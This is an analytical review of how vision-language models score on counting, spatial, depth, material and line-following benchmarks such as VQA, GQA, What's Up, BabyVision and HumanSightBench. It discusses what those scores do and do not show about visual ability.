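The reply is also about how a model should behave, while a benchmark score is supposed to be evidence of what the model can see. A model that says "yellow" for every banana will usually be right, and its developers have no reason to train it to stop, but it would give the same answers without seeing the picture. Those answers would also be of little use to the blind people whom Agrawal and colleagues hoped to help. Someone who asks what colour a banana is already knows that most are yellow, and probably wants to know whether this one has gone brown.

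## Do good scores mean that models can count and judge position?

A model that does well on VQA's counting questions can probably count a handful of ordinary objects, and one that does well on GQA's spatial questions can probably tell left from right. Because most of these questions are easy, the scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles harder counting or spatial tasks.

### The easy end of each ability

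People can tell at a glance how many objects there are, up to about four, which psychologists call subitising. Beyond that, they have to find every object, count each one once and keep track of which ones they have already counted. The only numbers among the ten most common answers in VQA v1 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a lot of its counting falls within the range that people can subitise.

Larger counts also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that a model handles each object correctly 98% of the time and that any mistake makes the total wrong. It would count 3 objects correctly 94% of the time, but 50 objects only 36% of the time. (Real mistakes sometimes cancel out, for example when a model misses one apple and counts another twice.) A test whose correct answers are all two or three would hardly distinguish this model from a perfect one.

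Left-right questions are easy partly because GQA and TDIUC leave out pairs of objects whose relation is unclear. This makes the reference answers more reliable but removes the borderline cases. A model can answer most of the remaining questions by comparing two positions in a flat picture, without estimating how far away anything is.

### How far can models count?

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMCountBench, a benchmark that tests counting on very simple pictures. The pictures show white triangles, squares and circles with black outlines, all the same size and never overlapping. Each picture contains one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each, and the model has to give the number of each kind.

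Eight models from 2024 and 2025 counted shapes surprisingly badly. The best, Qwen2.5 72B, gave the exact number 60% of the time when there was one kind of shape and 45% of the time when there were three kinds. GPT-4o scored 44% and 23%. A best score of 60% is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' claim that models count reliably when there is only one kind of shape. The wrong answers were usually close, though. With one kind of shape, Qwen2.5 72B was off by 4% on average.

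The paper attributes the lower scores for mixed shapes to the mixing. But each kind of shape has its own count of up to 20, so a picture with three kinds also contains about three times as many shapes as a picture with one. One example has 7 triangles, 15 circles and 10 squares. Crowding could explain at least part of the drop in scores.

Newer models vary enormously. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine of them on pictures of black dots and on photographs from two existing collections, one with 2 to 10 objects per picture and the other with 8 to 80. The dot column gives the largest number of dots up to which a model's exact accuracy stays at 80% or more:

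| Model | Dots | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 65.6% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62.2% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 58.9% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74.4% | 22% |

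Every model was at or near its ceiling with up to four dots, so a test limited to that range would have made all nine look about equally good. (The limit of 3 for Grok 4.20 comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 20.)

The two strongest Gemini models can count past 20, at least when the objects are plain dots, but they give the exact count for only about half of the photographs with 8 to 80 objects. They can cope with 150 dots, so the size of the number can't be the main problem. They probably have trouble picking out objects that overlap or blend into the background. Jia and colleagues also had the models place a numbered tag on each object they counted. Across the dot pictures and the crowded photographs, Gemini 3.7 Flash missed 14.5% of the objects and tagged only 1.3% twice.

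The tags were meant to help models count the way pointing helps a child, but they didn't help much. They raised accuracy on the photographs with few objects for four of the nine models, and only one of those gains was clearly larger than sampling error. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) reports that even with specialised vision tools, missed and merged objects remain a problem in pictures with more than 25 objects.

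Models can count almost as well as people in everyday photographs and still do badly on other counting questions. For *CompareBench*, Cai (2025) collected 2,000 photographs of things such as dogs, spoons and books, with one counting question for each. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of nine models, with scores of about 95%, and people scored 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the same model that scored 51% on the photographs with 8 to 80 objects. On the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*, the best model scored 27.5%.

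### Counting or remembering?

A model can also give the right number without counting if it has learned what the number usually is. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* by altering pictures of familiar things. They added a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

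The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five answered every question correctly, including the counting questions. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%:

| Subject of the question | Average accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12% |
| Parts of car and shoe logos | 6.13% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.25% |
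| Chess pieces | 26.25% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.44% |
| Optical illusions (yes/no) | 50.87% |

The illusion questions don't involve counting, half of their pictures are unaltered originals, and guessing would score about 50%. Without these questions, the average for counting falls to 11.4%. Across all seven subjects, about three-quarters of the answers matched what Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or, for the grids, from the surrounding pattern.

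These results make the perfect scores on the ordinary pictures less convincing as evidence of counting, since a model that answers "four" for a five-legged puma probably wasn't counting the legs of the four-legged one either. They don't prove that the models were unable to count to five. Removing the background more than doubled average accuracy, to 38.14%, which suggests that the familiar setting makes the usual answer more likely. Some of the altered pictures are also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% when they had limited time.

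In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea more cleanly. Their 554 pairs of pictures include normal animals and objects alongside versions with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. To separate remembering from ordinary difficulty with counting, they kept most of the numbers small and checked by hand that each change was easy to see.

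The 16 models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures use the majority answer of 25 people, so a single person would probably do a little worse. In 77% of the models' mistakes on altered pictures, the answer was the usual number. Models made this mistake most often when something had been removed, giving the usual number for about two-thirds of those pictures, compared with 22% to 36% of the pictures with something added.

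The rise from 17% to 49.5% isn't a reliable sign of progress, because the two scores come from different pictures and many of the changes in *CounterCount* are more obvious (for example, one giraffe has five heads). On another set of altered pictures, in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's counting accuracy falls from 93.2% to 15.1%.

High scores on normal pictures did not show which models looked most carefully. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6% on the altered pictures.

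Alzahrani and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the main test. Turning it on for four of the models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that some pictures were altered raised their average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The warning made almost no difference to people, who were already counting.

How much this affects VQA depends on the question. A model can easily answer "How many legs does the horse have?" from memory. "How many horses are there?" has no standard answer, so knowing about horses won't help much, although a model can still guess "2", as the blind baselines do.

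### Left and right in photographs

Models can also use knowledge of what is usual to answer questions about position. A mug is normally on a table, so a model could answer "on" without using the image. In the 2023 study that criticised GQA's mixed questions, Kamath and colleagues also introduced What's Up, a set of photographs for which this guess is useless.

One benchmark consists of 820 photographs of household objects in different positions, taken from a tripod with as little else changed as possible. Most are in sets of four, for example with a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of the same table. For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Each preposition is correct equally often, so guessing scores 25%.

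The best of the 18 models, a version of BLIP with extra training on VQA v2, scored 47.8% on What's Up, while people scored 100% on a sample of it. Kamath and colleagues describe this version of BLIP as close to human level on VQA v2. So in 2023 a model could do very well on the standard benchmark and still fail more than half the time on simple prepositions.

A test with colours suggests that the photographs weren't the problem. When Kamath and colleagues recoloured the objects in some of the pictures, four models of the CLIP family matched every picture to the caption with the right colour. The models averaged 31% when they had to match the same kind of picture to the caption with the right position. One likely reason is the training data, since only 0.2% of captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images, contained common spatial prepositions used in a spatial sense.

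*Lost in Space?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models now get near-perfect scores on What's Up, and describes basic spatial prepositions as largely solved. These models still struggle to work out how a camera moved between two pictures of a scene. Smaller models are less consistent. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2-VL-7B scores 100% on simple artificial pictures but 73% on What's Up photographs, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scores 100% and 88%.

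Even a perfect score on What's Up only covers fairly easy pictures, with two objects and very little in the background. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) found that the position of just one of the objects is enough to tell left from right in these photographs. A model might therefore only need to notice which side of the picture a mug is on, without comparing its position with that of the table.

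Left and right are harder to judge in more complicated scenes. *SpatialChain* (2026) deliberately favours complex examples in its test set, and Claude 4.6 correctly answers 76% of the "left of" questions and 83% of the "right of" questions. These two relations account for 641 questions, compared with 12 for "above", 4 for "below" and 3 for "behind", so the total score mostly measures performance on left and right.

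### Distance, size and angle

Position also involves how far apart things are, how big they are and which way they face. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) surveys the available benchmarks and finds that most concentrate on relations that ordinary words can express, such as "on", "next to" and "behind", in a static scene. It classifies 20 of the 21 benchmarks that use images or video as testing such relations.

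Many spatial benchmarks also have questions about quantities, but Liu and colleagues found that most of these only require counting, and few ask about distance, size, angle or volume. The researchers sort tasks into four levels of difficulty, from direct perception to problems that combine several kinds of reasoning. Of the 16 image or video benchmarks with quantitative questions, eight have only tasks at the lowest level. Five include tasks at the third or fourth level, so there is a real gap, but describing the coverage as "almost exclusively" superficial slightly overstates it.

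Counting is placed at the lowest level because a model only has to list things it can see. That is reasonable for three apples, but hard to defend for a photograph with 80 objects, where the best models in the test by Jia and colleagues fail about half the time. The number of objects and the clutter around them affect the difficulty at least as much as the type of question does.

Cai included some questions about size and depth in *CompareBench*. Each picture has four labelled objects or points, and the model has to say, for example, which object is longest or which is closest to the camera:

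| Model | Size (200 questions) | Depth and height above ground (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.5% | 75% |
| People | 98% | 98% |

With only 100 questions, the gap between 93% and 98% could be partly luck, but the gap on size is too large to be luck. These questions are simpler than judging a distance, because the model only has to pick one of four candidates. It could get the order right without being able to estimate whether the nearest object is one metre away or ten.

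Harder spatial questions remain difficult for late-2026 models. In *OpenVLHarness*, GPT-6 Luna without tools averages between 56.5% and 61.5% on five spatial reasoning benchmarks, depending on how much reasoning it is allowed. By contrast, the older GPT-5 is almost perfect on What's Up.

### Is the information missing or unused?

When a model miscounts, it may have failed to register the objects or failed to use the information after registering them. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked for where the failure occurs inside several open models. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projection converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

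They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. If a probe can predict the number of objects from the encoder's vectors, the encoder must have preserved information about the number. They also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels to check that good results didn't come from the probe's training alone.

The counting and position pictures were artificial, with one to four objects to count and four possible arrangements (above, below, left and right). Guessing scores 25% on either task. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

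| Task | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the projection | Model's written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Recognising dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Position | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

For counting, the encoder preserves the number well, but the language model doesn't fully use it. The loss is much larger for breeds and species, which suggests that even object recognition, the most familiar kind of visual question, includes hard cases that ordinary questions don't test.

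Chandhok and colleagues instead conclude that the encoder itself loses information about position, because the probe does poorly on the encoder's vectors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model's own answers are better than the probe's. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B scores 74.0%, against 50.5% for the probe on its encoder. A language model can't recover information that never reached it, and guessing from the question doesn't help here, since a language model without the image scored 25.6%.

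The probe is the more likely explanation. An encoder produces a separate vector for each patch of the picture, and Chandhok and colleagues averaged these vectors before training the probe. Averaging keeps much of the information about what is in the picture but can lose information about where it is. A later paper, *Discarded or Unreachable?*, supports this explanation. It reports 77% to 99% accuracy in distinguishing left from right on What's Up for several encoders, using a different kind of probe that relies on the part of the encoding that reverses when the picture is mirrored.

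*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) goes further by altering the codes that an image encoder attaches to each patch to mark its place in the picture. When the researchers mirrored the codes for horizontal position but left the patches alone, 99% to 100% of the answers changed on a set of left–right questions from What's Up, and between 72.1% and 94.9% switched to the opposite side. Mirroring the position codes inside the language model changed almost none of the answers. So newer models do use left–right information from the image encoder to answer these questions.

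Other studies support the finding by Chandhok and colleagues that models encode the information needed for small counts. In the study by Vo and colleagues, a probe on the image encoders identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, even though the models tested nearly always gave the wrong answer for altered animals. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the open models' attention to the relevant parts was lower when they answered wrongly. But artificially increasing that attention raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.3 points, so a lack of attention can't be the only cause of the errors.

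Encoders may preserve large counts less well than small ones. *GeoScope* (2026), a paper on answering questions about satellite images, cites research in which the internal representations of neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart as the number of objects grows. A model that miscounts the legs on a three-legged bird may therefore need different improvements from one that miscounts 60 apples.

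### Covering a type and covering its range

A benchmark can have many questions of one type and still test only part of the ability those questions are meant to measure. VQA v1 has about 63,000 "how many" questions, more than enough to measure a counting score precisely. Another 63,000 questions about two dogs or three cups would make the score more precise, but they wouldn't show how well the model counts large groups.

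A benchmark without high counts can hide large differences between models. In the test by Jia and colleagues, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-32B score 66.7% and 65.6% on photographs with 2 to 10 objects, but 12% and 25% on photographs with 8 to 80. Each set has about 100 pictures, so the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful, but the 13-point difference is probably real.

Easy questions still suit some purposes. VQA's counting questions provide reasonable evidence of whether a model is reliable with small numbers, which is what someone needs to count the people sitting at a table. The photographs with 8 to 80 objects would be a better test for counting boxes on a warehouse shelf.

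## Which visual abilities do the common questions leave out, and how do models do on them?

VQA and GQA rarely or never ask a model to pick out an odd item, follow a line, match shapes, judge how far away something is, or work out what an object could be used for. Researchers have built separate tests of these abilities. In early 2026, the best models scored far below people on the tests that people also took. Newer models do much better on some of the tasks, especially when they can enlarge the image.

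Here is a sample question for each ability, with the closest thing to it in the older datasets:

| Ability | Sample question | Closest thing in the older datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the odd item | In what way does one of these umbrellas differ from the rest? | GQA asks whether all the people in a picture are the same gender |
| Following a line | Which bin does the line from the apple core lead to? | None of GQA's 23 question types |
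| Matching shapes | Which piece fits the gap? | CLEVR compares cubes, spheres and cylinders |
| Depth | Which chair is closer to the camera? | "Behind" and "in front of" in CLEVR and GQA |
| Material | Which of the marked objects is made of slate? | Some questions in GQA and VQA v1, and many in CLEVR (metal or rubber) |
| Function | Which of the marked objects do people write on with chalk? | A few questions in VQA v1 and some in TDIUC |
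| Affordance | Which object could serve as a stepstool? | Some questions in TDIUC |

Function and affordance are easy to confuse. An object's function is what people made it for, while its affordances are everything its shape and parts allow someone to do with it. A hardback book is made for reading, but it is flat, rigid and easy to carry, so it could also serve as a small shield.

*HumanSightBench* builds on two 2024 benchmarks designed to test perception separately from knowledge. BLINK turns classic computer vision tasks into questions that need no special knowledge. People score 95.7% on it, according to *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). MMVP uses pairs of clearly different pictures that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, has trouble telling apart.

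### The odd one out

People notice an item at once if it differs from its neighbours in one basic feature, like a red dot among green ones. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice such items too. Its benchmark, SalBench, adds questions to two existing sets of images. One has 2,514 computer-made pictures, each with a 7 × 7 grid of shapes in which one shape differs in colour, size or orientation. The other has 2,001 photographs, each showing several similar objects, one of which stands out, often in more than one way.

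The model gets a list of features and has to name every one in which the odd item differs from the rest, but it doesn't have to point to the item. The list has three features for the grids and seven for the photographs (orientation, colour, focus, shape, size, location and pattern).

GPT-4o had an F1 score of 89.2 on the grids and 47.6 on the photographs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 86.7 and 48.2. F1 combines how often a model is right when it names a feature with how many of the real cases it finds. GPT-4o's photograph score is weak evidence for Dahou and colleagues' claim that models miss things that are obvious to people.

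GPT-4o seems to have had more trouble naming the difference than finding the odd object. Telling it where to look should have helped if it had simply failed to spot the object, but it scored 47.3 when the question gave the object's coordinates and 42.6 when a red box marked the object in the photograph.

Naming every difference can be hard for people too. If one umbrella is striped and the others are plain, it could be said to differ in pattern, in colour or in both. Dahou and colleagues acknowledge that even people find differences in focus difficult. They don't give a human score for the task, so we can't tell how far 47.6 is below human performance.

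The average also gives all seven features equal weight, as mean-per-type accuracy does for question types, although the odd object differs in colour in more than 80% of the photographs. This lowers GPT-4o's average because the model is best at colour, with an F1 score of around 90, while its scores for the other six features are mostly between 25 and 55. On a stricter and simpler measure, GPT-4o named exactly the right set of features for 45.2% of the photographs.

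The grids are better evidence, since each has only one correct answer. Dahou and colleagues sorted them by how much the odd shape differs from the others:

| How the odd shape differs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99.8% | 100% | 66.1% |
| Size | 93.3% | 59.1% | 36.8% |
| Orientation | 96.2% | 96.2% | 98.6% |

GPT-4o nearly always got the easy grids right, where the difference is obvious. It did little better than guessing among three features on the hard size questions, where the odd shape has between half and one and a half times the area of the others. A circle with 1.4 times the area of its neighbours is only about 18% wider, so many people would probably miss the difference at first glance. The results suggest that a model from 2024 could see obvious differences but not subtle ones in size or colour, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's title.

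*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) provides some of the missing comparison with humans. It scores 45 vision models against human data from earlier perception studies, on tasks that include finding an oddly coloured mark and recognising silhouettes.

### Materials and uses

*Perceptual Taxonomy* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PercepTax, a benchmark that tests whether models can work out what objects are made of and what people can do with them. It has 28,033 multiple-choice questions generated from templates, on 4,544 rendered scenes and 1,258 photographs. Coloured boxes in the image mark the candidate objects.

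To learn the properties of 3,173 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues had Google's Gemini describe each one, grouped the descriptions by shared properties, and asked people to check the groups. A program then filled in the question templates, as in CLEVR. Human reviewers discarded 31.7% of the resulting questions because of wrong labels, misplaced boxes and similar faults.

The questions come in four kinds. Description questions require a model to match an object to a short description. Spatial questions ask, for example, whether one object is left of another. Matching questions ask about a single property, such as which object is made of slate. The last kind, which Lee and colleagues call "taxonomy reasoning", requires a model to combine several properties. For example, to find a temporary stepstool, a model has to look for a rigid, stable, flat object of about the right height.

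| Kind of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro, photographs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rendered | GPT-5, photographs | GPT-5, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 92.2% | 59.6% | 88.6% | 51.7% |
| Spatial | 73.3% | 66.7% | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Matching one property | 81.0% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 42.3% |
| Combining properties | 63.4% | 52.9% | 59.2% | 45.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models recognise objects well but struggle to reason about their properties. The results on photographs support this, as both models score about 29 points lower in the last row than in the first. The drop is only six or seven points on the rendered scenes, where the models are already bad at description. The two abilities are also hard to separate, because some description questions are about an object's use, such as which object people write on with chalk.

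Material is the property models do worst on. On the combining questions about photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.0% for material and 67.2% for function, and GPT-5 scored 51.3% and 59.5%.

Lee and colleagues also had experts write 50 harder questions, one for each of 50 photographs. The best models, two versions of Qwen3-VL, answered 24% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14% (7 correct answers), but this rose to 34% (17 correct answers) when its instructions included one worked example that went step by step from the scene to the objects to their properties. A worked example can't improve how well a model sees, so some of the original failures must have come from how Gemini approached the questions.

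It is debatable how much of this is vision. A model that recognises a chalkboard can answer "slate" from general knowledge, without using any visual detail of the surface. That answer may be wrong, since many modern chalkboards are coated steel. The same applies to TDIUC's questions about what objects are for. PercepTax is a reasonable test of whether a model can combine sight with knowledge, but a low score doesn't show which of the two the model lacks. There is also no human score for comparison, and Gemini models may have an advantage because the labels started out as Gemini's descriptions.

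Lee and colleagues' table comparing PercepTax with earlier benchmarks slightly exaggerates what those benchmarks lack. It lists CLEVR and VQA v2 as having no questions about materials, although both have some. The table is more accurate about function and affordance, which hardly appear in either benchmark.

### Depth

How well models judge depth depends heavily on who chose the questions. Three models that did well on the depth and height questions in CompareBench, the benchmark by Cai, also appear in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), which gives scores on a newer test called PerceptionBench:

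| Model | CompareBench, depth and height | PerceptionBench, depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 48.8% |

The questions in PerceptionBench were written to isolate failures that models showed on other benchmarks, so we would expect low scores. Many of the comparisons in CompareBench may be easy. The three models also rank slightly differently on the two tests. Neither percentage is a general measure of a model's depth perception.

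Two other 2026 models do slightly better on PerceptionBench's depth questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 55.5% and Claude Fable 5 scores 51.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher on the benchmark's questions about locating objects (76.7%) and counting (62.4%).

### Matching shapes and following lines

BabyVision, which Chen and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is a benchmark of puzzles like those in children's activity books. They picked about 100 example images from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar images and found about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable image, and two experts independently checked every question. The final 388 questions fall into 22 subclasses in four groups: fine-grained discrimination, visual tracking, spatial perception and visual pattern recognition.

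Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions and scored 94.1%. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. These are the results for some of the subclasses:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the different one | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Find the same one | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Match a figure to its shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% |
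| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Observe lines | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Solve a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |

A subclass has fewer than 18 questions on average, so one question can change a model's score on it by about six points. Most gaps between models and adults are much larger, but the table doesn't reliably show which of two models is better at a particular task.

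Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that models turn a picture into something like a description before reasoning about it. This keeps "a red car on a road" but loses whatever is difficult to put into words, such as the exact curve of a jigsaw piece. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to follow three tangled lines from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. The model described a line curving down and along the bottom of the maze, but it had switched to a different line where two crossed.

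If following a line is hard to do in words, longer written reasoning wouldn't be expected to help. Some of their other results fit this explanation. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 1,400 similar puzzles, using a method that rewards correct answers and tends to produce longer written reasoning. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

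They also gave 280 of the puzzles to three image generators, which could draw the solution instead of describing it. The best one solved 18.3% of the puzzles, and none solved any of the mazes. These results count against the idea that language is the only obstacle, because if it were, drawing a route should be easier than describing one. However, image generators are different systems and may have weaknesses of their own.

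### Are the models worse than children?

BabyVision's most striking claim, its comparison of models with children, is also its weakest. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, or about four questions. The model did better than the average three-year-old, so the questions can't have been easy at that age, although Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly.

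*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap. On ten tasks with 50 questions each, children aged six and seven scored 95.3 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 67.3. GPT-5 was weakest at following paths and searching for targets, where it scored 48.0 and the children scored 95.8. Only three children took part, which is far too few to show what is normal at that age, but unusually able children are unlikely to explain a gap of 48 points.

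### Newer models and larger images

The January scores are already out of date, and some of the gap was due more to image size than to visual reasoning. *ResVision* (2026), published in December, describes a method of the same name that enlarges an image according to how much fine detail it contains. The model can then zoom in on a region, and it receives the enlarged region along with the full image.

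The table shows BabyVision scores for adults, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and for the average of four newer models (Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash):

| Group of tasks | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Four newer models | The same four with ResVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 92.3% | 46.2% | 42.3% | 78.1% |
| Visual tracking | 94.6% | 43.4% | 40.0% | 50.7% |
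| Spatial perception | 94.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% | 68.1% |
| Pattern recognition | 97.8% | 53.9% | 64.1% | 90.4% |

Enlarging a picture adds no information, so it must help because of how models process images. The encoder tested in *ResVision* turns each square of 32 × 32 pixels into one visual token. It blurs patterns that repeat more often than about once every 42 pixels, and a small object can share a token with its neighbours. Enlarging the picture to four times its width makes the same object span four times as many tokens horizontally.

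In one of the altered pictures by Vo and colleagues, a shoe has four white stripes instead of the usual three, but it is so small that the stripes cover only two tokens. The model answered "three". When the whole photograph was four times as large, the same model answered "four". At least in this case, the model seems to have given the usual number because it couldn't resolve the stripes, rather than because it disregarded visual information it had.

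A second experiment shows that blurring is only one cause of counting errors. It used small, clear shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. The model counted them correctly at least 93% of the time when there were fewer than ten shapes, 27% of the time when there were exactly ten, and never in the tests with more than ten. Yet a simple classifier could read the correct number from the encoder's tokens every time. The information had reached the language model, which apparently counted by moving along the tokens and failed when several shapes shared one. This is a more specific version of what Chandhok and colleagues found with one to four objects.

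So a good part of BabyVision's January gap in discrimination and pattern recognition probably came from how models received the images. The higher scores are fair, since the adults could presumably look at any part of a puzzle as often as they liked. The remaining gap in tracking is harder to explain by image input. With ResVision, the four models still score 44 points below adults, so Chen and colleagues' explanation or another one may still apply.

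None of the four models is a flagship from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the gap may be smaller for the strongest models. BabyVision is also unusually sensitive to image size. Enlarging the images without zooming raised the four models' average scores across 29 benchmarks by only 0.7 to 2.7 points.

### Five gates for a fair question

When a model fails a visual question, the question itself may be at fault. *HumanSightBench*, from November 2026, tries to rule this out by requiring every question to pass five gates:

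1. **Question clarity.** The wording has to settle matters such as whether a half-hidden object counts.
2. **Answer uniqueness.** There must be exactly one correct answer.
3. **Visual grounding.** The image alone has to justify the answer, without outside knowledge.
4. **Human solvability.** Three adults who haven't seen any model's answers must all answer correctly, within 60 seconds. They may zoom in but not edit the image.
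5. **Text-only shortcut filtering.** Reviewers remove or rewrite questions that someone could answer without the image.

The designers then removed questions that models already answered well, which left 2,876. They gave each question to eight models three times and counted it as solved if at least one of the three answers was correct, a measure called pass@3. The table shows the two best models and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same company as GPT-6 Astra:

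| Category | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 164 | 31.7% | 31.1% | 11.6% |
| Semantic recognition | 201 | 66.7% | 70.1% | 38.3% |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 181 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 46.4% |
| Visual tracking | 118 | 66.9% | 57.6% | 29.7% |
| Spatial understanding | 172 | 65.1% | 64.5% | 33.1% |
| Reading text | 1,318 | 58.0% | 62.7% | 28.8% |
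| Structured patterns (shapes and charts) | 722 | 82.5% | 73.1% | 57.9% |
| **All** | 2,876 | 65.6% | 63.9% | 37.2% |

These percentages don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the designers removed the questions that were easy for models. The paper doesn't report the models used for this screening, the threshold or the number of questions removed. A model used in the screening would score unfairly low, since some of the questions it could answer would be gone.

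The overall score also depends mostly on two categories, reading text and structured patterns, which make up 70.9% of the questions. A model could therefore be very bad at following lines and lose only a few points. The scores for separate categories don't have this problem, and they are more useful anyway.

Image size again makes the scores hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol received the images at their original resolution, while Qwen-3.8-Max received resized ones. Given what *ResVision* found about enlarging images, this difference could easily explain GPT-6 Astra's 1.7-point lead over Qwen-3.8-Max. The three adults could zoom in, which gave them an advantage over all the models.

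Pass@3, by contrast, overstates accuracy, because a model that gives a different answer each time has three chances to be right. GPT-6 Astra would therefore get fewer than 65.6% of the questions right on a single attempt.

### What the failures still show

Even so, GPT-6 Astra failed about 990 questions three times in a row, although three adults had each answered them correctly within a minute. Some of those failures may be marking errors, since a model marked the answers and the designers report no human check of its marking. But the questions don't need to be a representative sample to show that a strong model still fails at many things people find easy.

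In one cartoon, a speech bubble contains the word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra read it as "Grito" (Spanish for "shout") all three times, and so did three other models. This is the same kind of mistake as saying that a five-legged animal has four legs. In another picture, the outline of a panda is hidden in zigzag stripes, and the four models answered "cat", "tiger" or "fox".

The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is fairly informative, because both received the images at full size. If GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the screening, its scores are too low and the overall gain of 28 points is exaggerated. The gains are also very uneven, which would be harder to explain by screening alone:

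| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a line | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Following an outline | 61 | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Recognising mirror images | 64 | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |

Most models could barely follow lines in January, but the best model can now often do it, at least when it has three attempts. The sample of 25 questions is small, but an increase from 7 correct answers to 21 is too large to be luck. The increase also makes it less likely that turning pictures into words permanently limits this ability.

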